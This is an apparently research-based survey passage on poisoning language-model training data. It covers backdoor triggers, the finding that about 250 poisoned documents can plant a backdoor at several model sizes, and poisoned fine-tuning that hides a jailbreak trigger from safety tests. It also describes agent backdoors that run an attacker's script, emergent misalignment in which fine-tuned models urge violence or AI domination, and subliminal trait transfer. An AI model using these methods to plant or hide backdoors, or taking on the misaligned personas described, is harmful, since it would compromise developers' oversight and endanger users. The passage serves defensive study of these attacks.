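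*TextCloak* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) solves an approximate version of the two-level problem for open-ended text, with the data owner in the attacker's place. One language model rewrites a batch of questions, leaving the answers unchanged, and produces four versions of each batch. The program fine-tunes a fresh copy of a second model on each version and measures how badly that copy does on clean questions. It rewards the rewriter for the versions that did the most damage, with a penalty for any that changed the meaning or read unnaturally. Retraining for every candidate is practical because the batches are small and the fine-tuning adjusts only a small adapter.

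The table gives their results for Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with eight billion parameters. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Task | Before fine-tuning | After training on original text | After training on protected text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense reasoning | 78.7 | 91.9 | 37.7 |
| Mathematics | 20.7 | 38.5 | 34.5 |
| Multi-subject questions | 36.3 | 49.1 | 39.9 |
| Reading comprehension | 76.6 | 89.3 | 83.8 |
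| Coding | 74.0 | 80.2 | 72.9 |
| Medical questions | 63.6 | 67.3 | 41.2 |
| Average | 58.3 | 69.4 | 51.7 |

On three of the six tasks, training on the protected text made the model worse, so the text was not only withholding its value but also acting as ordinary untargeted poison. On the other three, the model still improved. In mathematics, the trainer kept more than three-quarters of the improvement the original text would have given, so an owner of mathematics problems would get very little protection.

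The results for other models are erratic. Qwen3-14B's score fell from 55.6% to 16.5% when it was trained on the protected multi-subject questions, but adding five random tokens to the end of each question lowered it further, to 12.3%. Mistral-7B lost only 1.3 points on reading comprehension. At least some of the large drops may therefore reflect how easily a particular model's fine-tuning goes wrong more than how well the protection works.

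Zhao and colleagues also tested ways a trainer could get around the protection. Adversarial training, which uses deliberately disturbed inputs to teach the model to ignore small changes, helped most, and removing punctuation helped least. The protection was also weaker when the trainer updated all the model's weights instead of a small part of them. Even so, the protected text generally kept its effect. Adding clean text from similar datasets barely helped. With only 20% protected text in the mix, accuracy on commonsense reasoning fell from 91.2% to 40.8%. The protected text had lower perplexity than the original, so a filter that looks for clumsy writing would probably miss it.

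The inventors ran these tests themselves, against countermeasures that existed when they published. Owners have a harder problem in the long run, because they can't change the protection on text already copied, while a trainer can keep the copy and wait for better methods. Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues made this argument in 2021 about photographs altered to defeat face recognition, and showed that newer models could overcome the alterations.

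In 2025, Foerster and colleagues presented LightShed, a program that detects pictures treated with Nightshade almost without error and removes most of the alteration. They trained it on examples they had made with Nightshade itself, which anyone can download. Opponents of any public protection tool can generate unlimited training examples in the same way, so this kind of protection is probably temporary.

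A trainer with a clean test set can respond to a drop of 54 points by discarding the dataset, without needing a countermeasure. This is still a success for the data's owner, since the data goes unused.

### The price of breadth

An attacker who wants the trainer to keep using the model has to avoid doing noticeable damage. But a small general decline in performance makes a task unsafe only if it was already near the limit of what the user would tolerate. Making a large part of the operating space unsafe takes a lot of damage, which will show up in the figures that developers watch most closely during training.

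Developers can notice the damage without training a clean copy of the model for comparison. Loss on clean text follows predictable power laws in model size, data and computation, as Halder and colleagues note, so a developer can forecast the loss and investigate if the actual figure is higher. A 0.05% rise in perplexity would probably be indistinguishable from normal variation between runs, but it would also do very little harm.

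Damage from poisoned fine-tuning data is relatively easy to undo. Two hundred protected examples in a set of 1,000 were enough to ruin the models that Zhao and colleagues trained, but a team in that position can go back to the original model and has usually lost only a few hours.

The power law depends on the poison rate, so if a developer doubles the amount of pre-training data, the attacker needs twice as much poison to do the same damage. At the medical study's rate of 0.001%, poisoning a trillion-token dataset would take 10 million tokens of misinformation, a hundredth of what a rate of 0.1% requires, and standard benchmarks might well miss the effect. Backdoors can take even less poison, because the attacker needs a roughly fixed number of documents however large the dataset is.

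## Backdoors learned from training data

Clean data on the same subjects weakens the effect of untargeted poison, but it does little against backdoor poison because it almost never contains the trigger. A small amount of backdoor poison can therefore produce a reliable backdoor without affecting the model's ordinary performance.

### How a trigger takes hold

Tianyu Gu, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt and Siddharth Garg introduced the attack, with its patched and relabelled images, in their 2017 paper *BadNets*. A very simple classifier is enough to show why it works. Suppose it reads handwritten digits and gives each picture a score for "7":

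score = w·x + v·t

Here x describes the shape of the digit, t is 1 if the picture has the patch and 0 if it doesn't, and w and v are weights. The attacker adds patched pictures of other digits, all labelled "7".

The weight v starts at zero. When the training program reaches a patched 3 labelled "7", the score for "7" is far too low, so the program raises the weights that feed into it, including the weights for the shape of a 3 and v, the weight for the patch. When it later reaches an ordinary 3 with the correct label, the score for "7" is too high, so it lowers the shape weights again. It doesn't change v, because t is 0 and v therefore has no effect on the score. Over many rounds, the ordinary pictures keep bringing the shape weights back to sensible values, while each patched picture raises v a little, until the patch outweighs the shape.

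On a picture without the patch, v·t is zero no matter how large v is, so the classifier works as before. How much v grows depends mainly on how many patched pictures the program has processed, and hardly at all on how many clean ones came in between. But real networks have no separate weight for the trigger and use the same weights for many purposes, so clean training can weaken a backdoor.

In this account, clean data helps the attacker by ruling out the digit's shape as an explanation for the label. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Homeopathic Learning* on a small network that could already read all ten digits. They fine-tuned it on 500 patched pictures of the digits 0 to 4, labelled "7", along with correctly labelled pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9. Then they put the patch on new pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9, digits they had not poisoned in training, and the network read only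 9.8% of them as 7. When they added 9,000 unpatched, correctly labelled pictures of 0 to 4 to the training data, the figure rose to 60.5%, and the network still almost never misread an unpatched picture as a 7. Adding the same number of extra 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s instead lowered the figure to 6.2%, so the increase came from the contrast between patched and unpatched pictures of the same digits, not from the amount of data.

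They also offer a formula for the strength of a backdoor, L, on a scale from 0 to 1:

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q (from 0 to 1) is how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c represent how hard it is for training to tie the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500 and 5,000 poisoned examples, L is 0.03 with no clean data, 0.63 with 5,000 closely matching clean examples and 0.76 with 100,000. Clean data can't raise L above 1/(1 + c/n_p), which is 0.77 here and would be 0.25 with 500 poisoned examples. The formula is a hypothesis, and it doesn't explain why large amounts of poison sometimes work without clean data.

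Clean training data also keeps a backdoor hidden. *SilentCall* (2026) describes a backdoor that makes an AI agent secretly call a piece of software when a prompt contains a trigger. Of 36 models that learned the backdoor from training sets with at least as much clean data as poisoned data, 31 made the call on at most 2% of prompts without the trigger.

*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) proves that, for a single artificial neuron sorting inputs into two classes, the change in clean accuracy shrinks with the square of the poison rate. This is because the poison shifts the boundary between the classes so that, to a first approximation, one class loses as much accuracy as the other gains. A lower poison rate requires a stronger, more conspicuous trigger. If the neuron can only weigh features it already has, an attacker who cuts the poison rate a hundredfold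 needs a trigger ten times as strong. If it can develop a new feature, as modern networks do, the trigger needs to be only about three times as strong. Experiments on three standard collections of small images also showed that feature learning gives attackers this advantage.

### 250 documents in 260 billion tokens

Until 2025, researchers studying poisoned pre-training usually assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. Larger models train on more data, so under that assumption they are harder to attack. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions tested the assumption by keeping the number of poisoned documents fixed while increasing model size.

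The researchers trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for getting the best model from a given amount of computation, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount. For each of these eight combinations of model and dataset size, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. They ran each setup three times with different random seeds, producing 72 models.

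The backdoor was meant to make the model write gibberish. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then random tokens. To test a model, the researchers gave it 300 openings from ordinary documents, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of what it wrote. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, because at that level the text was noticeably degraded.

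With 100 documents, the attack failed. With 250, it worked at every model size, and by the end of training the increase was over 200. The researchers didn't try any number in between, so the minimum could be anywhere from 101 to 250. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so for the largest model the arithmetic is:

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 poisoned tokens

13 billion parameters × 20 = 260 billion training tokens

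420,000 ÷ 260 billion ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%

That is about one poisoned document per billion tokens. The same documents made up 0.0035% of the 600-million-parameter model's training data, a share 22 times as large, but the backdoor was about equally strong. If the attack required poisoning 0.1% of the largest dataset, an attacker would have to supply about 155,000 documents of that length.

The models also learned the backdoor after processing similar numbers of poisoned documents. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a different backdoor, which made the model switch from English to German after the trigger. They resumed training Pythia, an open 6.9-billion-parameter model, from a checkpoint saved halfway through, and varied the poison rate from 0.1% to 5%. Runs that had processed the same number of poisoned samples had similar success rates, whatever the poison rate.

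The number of poisoned samples needed wasn't perfectly constant. Training programs process examples in batches and adjust the weights once per batch, and when a batch contained many poisoned samples, the model needed more of them in total. The researchers suspect that the number of separate adjustments matters more than the number of samples. If so, an attack needs close to the fewest samples when they are scattered thinly across the training data, as a real attacker's web documents probably would be.

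The result changes which data sources a model's owner has reason to worry about. If a few hundred poisoned documents are enough, a small forum or a single contributor's uploads can put a model in doubt, which enlarges the untrusted region. The owner could ignore sources that small if the attack depended instead on the poisoned share of the training data.

### Poisoned fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues repeated the test on fine-tuning, this time with a more harmful behaviour. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight chatbot, to refuse dangerous requests unless the trigger followed them. Whether this worked depended largely on the number of poisoned examples, even as the dataset grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. According to a curve they fitted to the results, that hundredfold increase means only three or four more poisoned examples are needed. They caution that other curves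 could fit nearly as well.

Researchers used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to train GPT-3.5-turbo to switch into German. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples produced a success rate above 80% at all three dataset sizes they tried. The learning rate, which controls how far each adjustment moves the weights, made more difference than the amount of clean data. The attack needed 20 poisoned examples at the highest learning rate and 90 at the lowest. The developer chooses the learning rate, and an attacker who only contributes data usually won't know it.

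The backdoored chatbots still behaved normally when the trigger was absent. One version of Llama, trained on 100 poisoned examples out of 1,000, refused every dangerous request without the trigger and complied with 96% of those that had it. It also refused 93% of requests with a similar-looking but incorrect trigger. A developer who tested it only with dangerous requests that lacked the trigger would have concluded that its safety training had worked.

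### Whether later training removes a backdoor

Commercial models are trained further after pre-training, so a backdoor learned in pre-training can harm users only if it survives the later training. The best-known early evidence that backdoors can persist comes from *Sleeper Agents*, published by Evan Hubinger and colleagues in 2024. They fine-tuned Anthropic's Claude models to misbehave when a trigger was present, in one case by writing vulnerable code. Standard safety training often failed to remove the behaviour, particularly in larger models and in models that reasoned in a hidden scratchpad first. Because the researchers had full control of the fine-tuning, the experiment showed that a well-established backdoor can survive safety training, but it did not test whether an outsider could establish one through pre-training data.

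*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Yiming Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether backdoors survive later training when 0.1% of the pre-training data is poisoned. A backdoor that made the model output random tokens after a strange word survived, but one that made it comply with dangerous requests mostly didn't. This may be because safety training works directly against compliance with dangerous requests but doesn't target the gibberish.

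Souly and colleagues found that their own backdoors faded. When they kept training Pythia on clean text for at least another 1,700 steps, the German-switching behaviour declined slowly, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. Clean fine-tuning on 100,000 examples brought Llama's backdoor close to zero when all the poison came at the beginning. They also simulated safety training by teaching the poisoned models to answer German questions in English. For GPT-3.5-turbo, 50 to 100 such examples greatly weakened the backdoor. For Pythia, 2,000 examples almost eliminated it. (A later paper on agents cites this study as evidence that pre-training backdoors survive fine-tuning, but its appendices report the opposite.)

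The simulation favoured the defender because it trained the models on almost the exact opposite of the planted behaviour. A real developer doesn't know what the attacker planted and can only train against misbehaviour in general. The paper says that it didn't test realistic safety training. It also lists as open questions whether more complex behaviours need more poisoned data and which defences would work against such small amounts.

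### An agent that runs an attacker's command

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), mostly from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, poisoned pre-training data and took a model through a complete training process. They built a command-line agent, a language model whose output a program runs as commands on the user's computer. The planted behaviour was to issue a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's server. Because the attacker can rewrite the script at any time, one memorised command gives them lasting and flexible access.

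The researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. They then gave each model clean post-training in three stages. It learned from about 144,000 example answers, then from pairs of better and worse replies on safety, and finally by trial and error on command-line tasks that a program could check.

Hu and colleagues compared two kinds of poison. Some documents imitated conversations in which a user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the command. Others stated the rule in ordinary technical prose, such as a note about a software change, as a fact about how some system works. The prose was far more effective. In the 4-billion-parameter model, it produced the command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of test prompts with one kind of trigger, against 3.2% for the imitation conversations. They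 suggest that later training on conversations overwrites a learned style of reply but has little effect on a learned fact. The prose is also harder to filter out of the training data because it has no telltale format.

They also compared two kinds of trigger. The *rare string* was a sequence of characters that almost never occurs in normal text, so the attacker would have to place it where the agent would read it. The *ordinary string* was a company's name inside a file path, which could appear in an employee's request without the attacker doing anything. The table gives results for the prose poison after all the clean training, averaged over three runs.

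| Parameters | Ordinary string, any of 32 tries | Ordinary string, single try | Rare string, any of 32 tries | Rare string, single try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The figures for 32 tries are relevant when an attacker needs to succeed only once against an agent that many people use, but they can mislead. If every attempt with the rare string had an independent 1.8% chance, about 44% of prompts would produce the command at least once in 32 tries, but only 10.5% did. A few prompts must trigger the backdoor often while most almost never do, so an attacker gains less from repeating the same request than if the attempts were independent.

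Success rose with model size for both triggers, although the runs varied a lot. With the ordinary string, the three 1.7-billion-parameter models ranged from 24.4% to 83.5% over 32 tries. The first stage of clean training raised the largest model's average success from 30.2% to 92.0%, because the model hadn't learned to respond in the agent's format before then. The other two stages barely changed the average.

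The backdoor left few other signs. On 300 ordinary command-line requests, the finished models never produced the attacker's command, and they did about as well as unpoisoned models on tests of general ability. The unpoisoned models never produced the command at all.

The gap between the two triggers is probably smaller than it looks. Hu and colleagues tested the ordinary string with requests to set up software, some of which already mentioned a remote script. They tested the rare string with unrelated tasks, such as listing files, and removed any request to download or install something. A command that fetches and runs a script is a more natural answer to a set-up request. Their reported controls don't include set-up requests with another company's path, so it isn't clear how much of the 92.7% is due to the trigger rather than the type of request.

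### Triggers that users supply themselves

The kind of trigger strongly affects how many tasks a backdoor makes unsafe. If the trigger is a rare string, a task is unsafe only if the attacker can get that string into the model's input, so an agent that reads only what its owner types is fairly safe. If the trigger is an ordinary string, the user's own files or subject can set off the backdoor, so every susceptible task in which the string appears is unsafe.

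This can make the same backdoor negligible for most users and disastrous for a few. Suppose 1,000 equally large firms use an agent, and the trigger is one firm's name in a file path. Across all users, no more than 0.1% of requests would contain the trigger. At the targeted firm, nearly every request might, and the firm can't remove its name from its files without making the agent much less useful. Renaming a few folders wouldn't help, because Hu and colleagues found that the backdoor worked about as well on file paths that weren't in the poisoned data as on those that were (92.0% against 92.2%, before the last two stages of training).

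An ordinary trigger also has a drawback for the attacker, who can't control when it goes off. An employee may set it off on the first day and notice a strange command, whereas a backdoor with a rare trigger stays inactive until the attacker uses the string. An attacker who wants to target one organisation without access to it would probably still prefer the ordinary string, because the developer's tests are unlikely to include that organisation's file paths.

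### When the task is the trigger

A backdoor's trigger can be as ordinary as the task itself. In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 12 open-weight models with 2 to 32 billion parameters on 1,000 clean examples from 20 tasks. They added ten poisoned examples of another task, such as writing a poem from a title, whose answers mentioned something the attacker had chosen, such as a particular country or year. After training, they counted how often new poems mentioned it.

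Averaged over all the models and versions of the attack, 38.8% of the poems contained the planted content. With the version that worked best on poems, the rate exceeded 70% for every model but one, and the highest was 91.5%. On other tasks, the planted content appeared 0.47% of the time on average, and scores on standard benchmarks moved by about one percentage point. Model size made no clear difference.

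Some models learned a general rule from the ten poisoned examples. When the poisoned poems mentioned seven different years from a list of 56, the models later used an average of 39 of the 56, most of which had never appeared in the poisoned data. The models didn't generalize this way with people's names, and mostly repeated the two or three they had already seen. When the attack used a single fixed word or name, mentioning it five times in each poisoned example produced a success rate of 57.7%, compared with 26.0% for one mention.

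The same method that harmlessly put a country's name in a poem might put a company's product into shopping advice, which would make that entire task unsafe. The attack was weaker when the output was longer or the user's request left less room for invention. Average success was only 22.0% and 12.3% on two story-writing tasks in which the user supplied an outline or a list of facts.

The experiment's clean data contained no examples of the poisoned task, which favoured the attacker because no honest poems counteracted the poisoned ones. In a real dataset with thousands of honest poems, ten poisoned ones would have to compete with them, much as untargeted poison does. The number of poisoned examples needed stays nearly constant only if the clean data lacks the trigger, and it won't lack the trigger when the trigger is a common task. An attacker would do better to choose a task that the developer's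 data barely covers.

The training method also made a large difference. Average success was 43.1% when Sun and colleagues trained only a small adapter, but 4.7% when they updated all the weights. They attribute this to the poison's influence spreading more thinly across the full model. But they also used a learning rate ten times lower for full training, and Souly and colleagues had found that lower learning rates require more poison. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, so it is too early to recommend full training as a defence.

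### Harder behaviours and larger models

The 250-document result is for a very simple behaviour in models far smaller than the leading commercial ones. Other experiments used widely varying numbers of poisoned examples.

| Planted behaviour | When the poison enters | Poisoned examples | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | Pre-training | 100 | No backdoor |
| Gibberish | Pre-training | 250 | Backdoor at every size, before any later training |
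| Switching to German | Fine-tuning | 50 to 90 | Over 80% success |
| Hidden software call | Fine-tuning | Under 750 | No backdoor |
| Hidden software call | Fine-tuning | About 1,000 | Backdoor in many runs |
| Attacker's command | Pre-training, then clean training | 250 | 0% in five runs |
| Attacker's command | Pre-training, then clean training | About 500,000 | Up to 92.7% in 32 tries |

*SilentCall* provides good evidence that the number of poisoned examples also matters for a more complex behaviour, a hidden software call, but that the number needed is higher. It reports 161 training runs on a 4-billion-parameter model. No attack succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even where 750 would have been nearly half the dataset, and near that threshold the outcome depended on the random seed. But the amount of clean data varied only fourfold, a much weaker test than the hundredfold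 range that Souly and colleagues used.

Complicated triggers also require more data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) describes backdoors that respond only when several strings appear together. With ten strings, most runs hadn't learned the rule reliably after 10,000 examples. An attacker who wants a trigger that nobody will set off by accident may therefore have to supply a lot of data.

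The agent experiments are the most direct test of a harmful behaviour planted in pre-training, and they give little support for the figure of 250 documents. After the clean training, all five models that had received 250 poisoned documents ignored the trigger. With 2,500 documents in 100 billion tokens, the largest model ran the command at least once in 32 tries on 1.4% of prompts with the rare string, and in 0.07% of single tries. With 50,000 documents, the figures were lower, at 0.8% and 0.04%, which shows how noisy these single runs are.

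The same number of documents also had different effects at different scales. With 50,000 documents and the rare string, success over 32 tries was 0.6% for the smallest model, trained on 15 billion tokens, 20.8% for the middle one, trained on 40 billion, and 0.8% for the largest, trained on 100 billion. These figures should be similar if the number of documents alone decided the outcome. But each model was trained only once in this setup, and results elsewhere in the study varied widely between runs, so this is weak evidence against the idea that a fixed number of documents has the same effect at every scale. Still, nobody has yet demonstrated that idea for a backdoor of this kind.

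Leading commercial models are even further from the tested conditions. If a developer trained one on a hypothetical 20 trillion tokens, 250 documents of the same length would make up about 0.000002% of the training data, a share roughly 77 times smaller than any that Souly and colleagues tested. The theory offers limited help in extrapolating that far. Seddik and Seddik's model assumes unlimited data, so it can describe only the poison rate, and it still predicts that an attacker needs a stronger trigger as that rate falls. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) concludes that the 250-document result makes poisoning of the data supply more plausible, but doesn't prove that the same number could make a frontier model steal data.

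However, both larger studies give some reason to expect bigger models to be more vulnerable. Souly and colleagues saw no sign that the number of poisoned documents needed rises over a 43-fold range of dataset sizes, and Hu and colleagues saw attack success increase with every step up in model size. Bigger models tend to learn more from each rare example, and this should apply to poisoned examples as much as to accurate ones. But developers of large models do far more post-training than either team did, and often put their best data near the end of pre-training. It is unclear whether these practices would remove a backdoor.

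A developer should probably assume that a few hundred poisoned documents could be enough to implant a simple behaviour at any scale. Published estimates for a complex behaviour range from about a thousand examples placed directly in the fine-tuning data to half a million scattered through the pre-training data. At the inclusion rate that Graf and colleagues estimated for web comments, an attacker would have to post over 12 million comments to get half a million documents into the training data, compared with about 6,300 comments for 250 documents.

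## Narrow training data that changes behaviour broadly

Fine-tuning a model on one narrow task can change how it behaves on unrelated tasks. In most of the attacks described so far, the model learns the behaviour that the poisoned examples show, so an owner who finds poisoned database code in the training data would test the model's database code. When the poison changes behaviour more broadly, its subject is a poor guide to which tasks have become unsafe.

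### Insecure code and unrelated questions

The best-known example is *emergent misalignment*, which Jan Betley and colleagues first reported in February 2025. Misalignment here means behaviour that goes against the developer's intentions, such as deceiving users or encouraging violence. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiment and adds several new ones.

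Researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that had a security flaw and no comment or warning. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on similar requests. The researchers also asked it eight open-ended questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Another model judged about 20% of the answers misaligned. The fine-tuned model told a user who was tired of her husband to consider hiring a hitman, and claimed that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate rose to about 50%, while weaker models showed almost no effect.

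The researchers had picked those eight questions because they produced interesting answers. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the rate was 6% on 48 questions the researchers had chosen before seeing any results. Neither set represents what people normally ask a chatbot, so neither figure measures how broad the unsafe region is.

Betley and colleagues also trained models on control datasets. Secure code didn't cause similar misalignment, and neither did insecure code that the user had asked for, for instance to teach a class. The researchers concluded that the assistant's apparent intent matters, since the insecure code was the same whether or not the user had asked for it. However, in *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-4.1 models trained on the classroom data gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time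 when the test questions were put inside a similar classroom request.

Training on wrong answers can have the same effect as training on bad code. In the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on datasets of wrong answers about subjects including health, law and car maintenance. Every dataset made the model broadly misaligned. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones, which helps an attacker because reviewers are more likely to miss subtle errors.

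Fine-tuning can also tie the misalignment to a trigger. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that a 14-billion-parameter model trained on medical data gave misaligned answers 18.5% to 22.8% of the time when the trigger was present, and at most 0.5% of the time when it wasn't.

*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment* (2026) reports that the misalignment spreads more easily from one topic to another than from one kind of task to another. A model that has learned to be a bad tutor in one subject is likely to be a bad tutor in others, but less likely to misbehave when asked for a critique. An owner trying to find which other tasks are unsafe should therefore start by testing the same kind of task in other subjects.

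### Personas learned in pre-training

Wang and colleagues propose that the misalignment comes from characters the model learned to imitate during pre-training. Pre-training text contains villains, cynics and con artists as well as helpful experts. If fine-tuning rewards bad answers, the model can fit the data by strengthening its representation of a character who would give them. That character would also give bad answers on unrelated subjects, such as marriage and world government.

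A toy calculation shows what this implies for an attacker. Suppose the model's answers come from a mixture of a careful assistant, who writes insecure code 5% of the time, and a malicious one, who writes it 80% of the time. If the model learned like an ideal statistician, each insecure example would multiply the odds in favour of the malicious character by 0.80/0.05 = 16, and each secure example would divide them by 0.95/0.20 = 4.75. With a share f of insecure examples, the average change in the logarithm of the odds per example is

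f · ln 16 − (1 − f) · ln 4.75

This is positive only if f is above about 0.36. Below that share, the clean examples outweigh the insecure ones, however long the training lasts. But if the insecure examples all share some feature that the clean ones lack, the model can learn separate odds of the malicious character for prompts with that feature, and the clean examples no longer lower those odds.

Real training is more complicated than this, and the threshold depends on invented numbers. Still, Wang and colleagues found that broad misalignment needs a lot of bad data. Of the mixtures they tried, it first appeared when 25% of the health advice examples were bad, and when 75% of the code examples were.

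The evidence for the persona explanation comes from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into millions of features. The researchers looked for features that became more active after fine-tuning on bad data, then tested 1,000 of them by artificially strengthening each one in the original GPT-4o. The feature with the strongest control over misalignment was most active on quotes from morally questionable characters, and the researchers named it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and suppressing it made the misaligned models behave better. The change in this one feature was enough to distinguish the misaligned models from the others in the comparison.

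*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four open-weight models. Strengthening a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. A search of a million web documents for text that activated these features turned up recurring stories about villains and domination.

One persona may not explain every case. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) compares the internal changes that different datasets cause. Bad medical and financial advice had similar effects, but insecure code changed the model in a different direction. Removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on bad medical advice made it more misaligned.

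*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) gives a rival explanation, that narrow fine-tuning erodes a model's safety training. Schreiber and Goldstein's results offer some support for this, since the models that behaved better at the start deteriorated more. But erosion can't be the whole explanation, because Betley and colleagues produced the effect in a base model that had never had safety training, and Wang and colleagues produced it in a version of GPT-4o that had not learned to refuse harmful requests.

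If fine-tuning mainly strengthens an existing persona, a little more training should weaken it again. Wang and colleagues took a model trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code and trained it on secure code for 35 steps. At four examples per step, that is about 140 examples, although the paper gives the number as 120 in one place and 200 in another. The model's misalignment score fell to 0.1%. Training on correct health advice, which has nothing to do with code, lowered the score to 0.5% in the same number of steps. Some other kinds of misbehaviour hadn't fully disappeared after 180 steps.

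*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to be careful with results like this. The researchers repeatedly misaligned and realigned models, and the apparently rapid recovery largely disappeared once they controlled for answer length.

### Harmful behaviour from harmless facts

A reviewer who reads all the training data can notice insecure code or bad medical advice. But in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025), Betley and a partly different team used data in which every example was harmless.

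Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 questions with answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. All 90 questions asked for the answer in the same unusual format. The model behaved normally until a question asked for that format, and then it answered as Hitler. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on the same data. Those models gave Hitler's name 31% of the time when asked for their own in that format, and gave misaligned answers to 11% of the unrelated test questions.

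In that experiment, the data contained the trigger (the format) but not the harmful behaviour. With an *inductive backdoor*, the data contains neither. The team trained a model on the goals of the benevolent machine in the second *Terminator* film. When the prompt gave the year as 1984, the year in which the first film is set, the model adopted the murderous goals of that film's machine. It inferred both the trigger and the behaviour from what it had already learned about the films. Such a backdoor would be extremely hard to find by reading the data. It would also be hard for an attacker to control, because they can only use associations that the model learned in pre-training and have to guess how it will extend them.

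*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) describes an automated search for datasets that give a small Qwen model behaviour unrelated to their content. Of the datasets found, 72% had the same side effect on all five other models tested. The figure was 53% for the most surprising datasets, whose side effects no auditor could pick from a list. An attacker who wants poisoned data that auditors can't interpret therefore gives up some reliability, but about half of these datasets still work on models the attacker never used.

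Changing a model's behaviour broadly may not require fine-tuning. In *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, Berczi, Kim and colleagues put harmless facts about Hitler in the prompt of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model. After about ten facts, the model began to identify as Hitler, and its alignment score on unrelated questions fell from about 92 to 53. The change followed an S-shaped curve, which would be expected if each fact multiplied the odds of the persona, as in the toy calculation.

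### Traits hidden in unrelated data

*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud et al., 2025) showed that traits can pass between models through data that, unlike harmless facts about Hitler, has no visible connection to the trait.

"Subliminal Learning" (Cloud et al., 2025) describes experiments in which researchers told a "teacher" model that it loved a particular animal, such as cats, and asked it to continue sequences of random numbers. They discarded any answer containing anything besides numbers, then fine-tuned a "student" model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often named the teacher's. The preference transferred in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and an open-weight Qwen model, but only when the teacher and student shared the same base model.

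Some algebra shows why a common starting point helps. Suppose the student has weights θ and the teacher has weights θ + δ, where δ is a small change that gives it the trait. On any input, their outputs differ by roughly Jδ, where J is a matrix showing how much each output responds to each weight. If the student trains to reduce the squared difference, its first step changes its weights by η · JᵀJδ, where η is the learning rate. To see whether this step goes in the teacher's direction, take its product with δ. Leaving out η, that is

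δ · JᵀJδ = |Jδ|²

which is never negative. A small enough step therefore never points away from the teacher, even if the inputs are only numbers. This doesn't guarantee that the student will go far enough to acquire the trait, and it says nothing about a student that starts from different weights.

In the cat experiment, the teacher differed from the student only in its prompt. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) treats the prompt as a shift in the teacher's internal activity that the student learns to copy. When adding that shift directly to a model didn't produce a preference, as with frogs and giraffes, students didn't learn the preference from numbers either. The shift also helped most in predicting text from the same model, which would explain why traits pass less easily between different models.

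The condition isn't absolute. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports that preferences passed between small models with different starting weights, and even different sizes. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), however, a Qwen student gained 16.8 percentage points in letter counting from a Qwen teacher's answers to unrelated questions, while a student from Nvidia's Nemotron family gained nothing. An attacker would still do best to use the victim's base model, which is easy if the victim fine-tunes a popular open-weight one.

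The attacker would also have to guess how the victim trains and uses the model. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect depends on the size of the adapter and disappears when training updates all the weights. The effect also depends on the model's standing instructions. One student was trained to prefer wolves under instructions that called it ChatGPT. It mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers under those instructions, but in only 0.9% under instructions that called it Qwen, below the untrained model's 8.9%.

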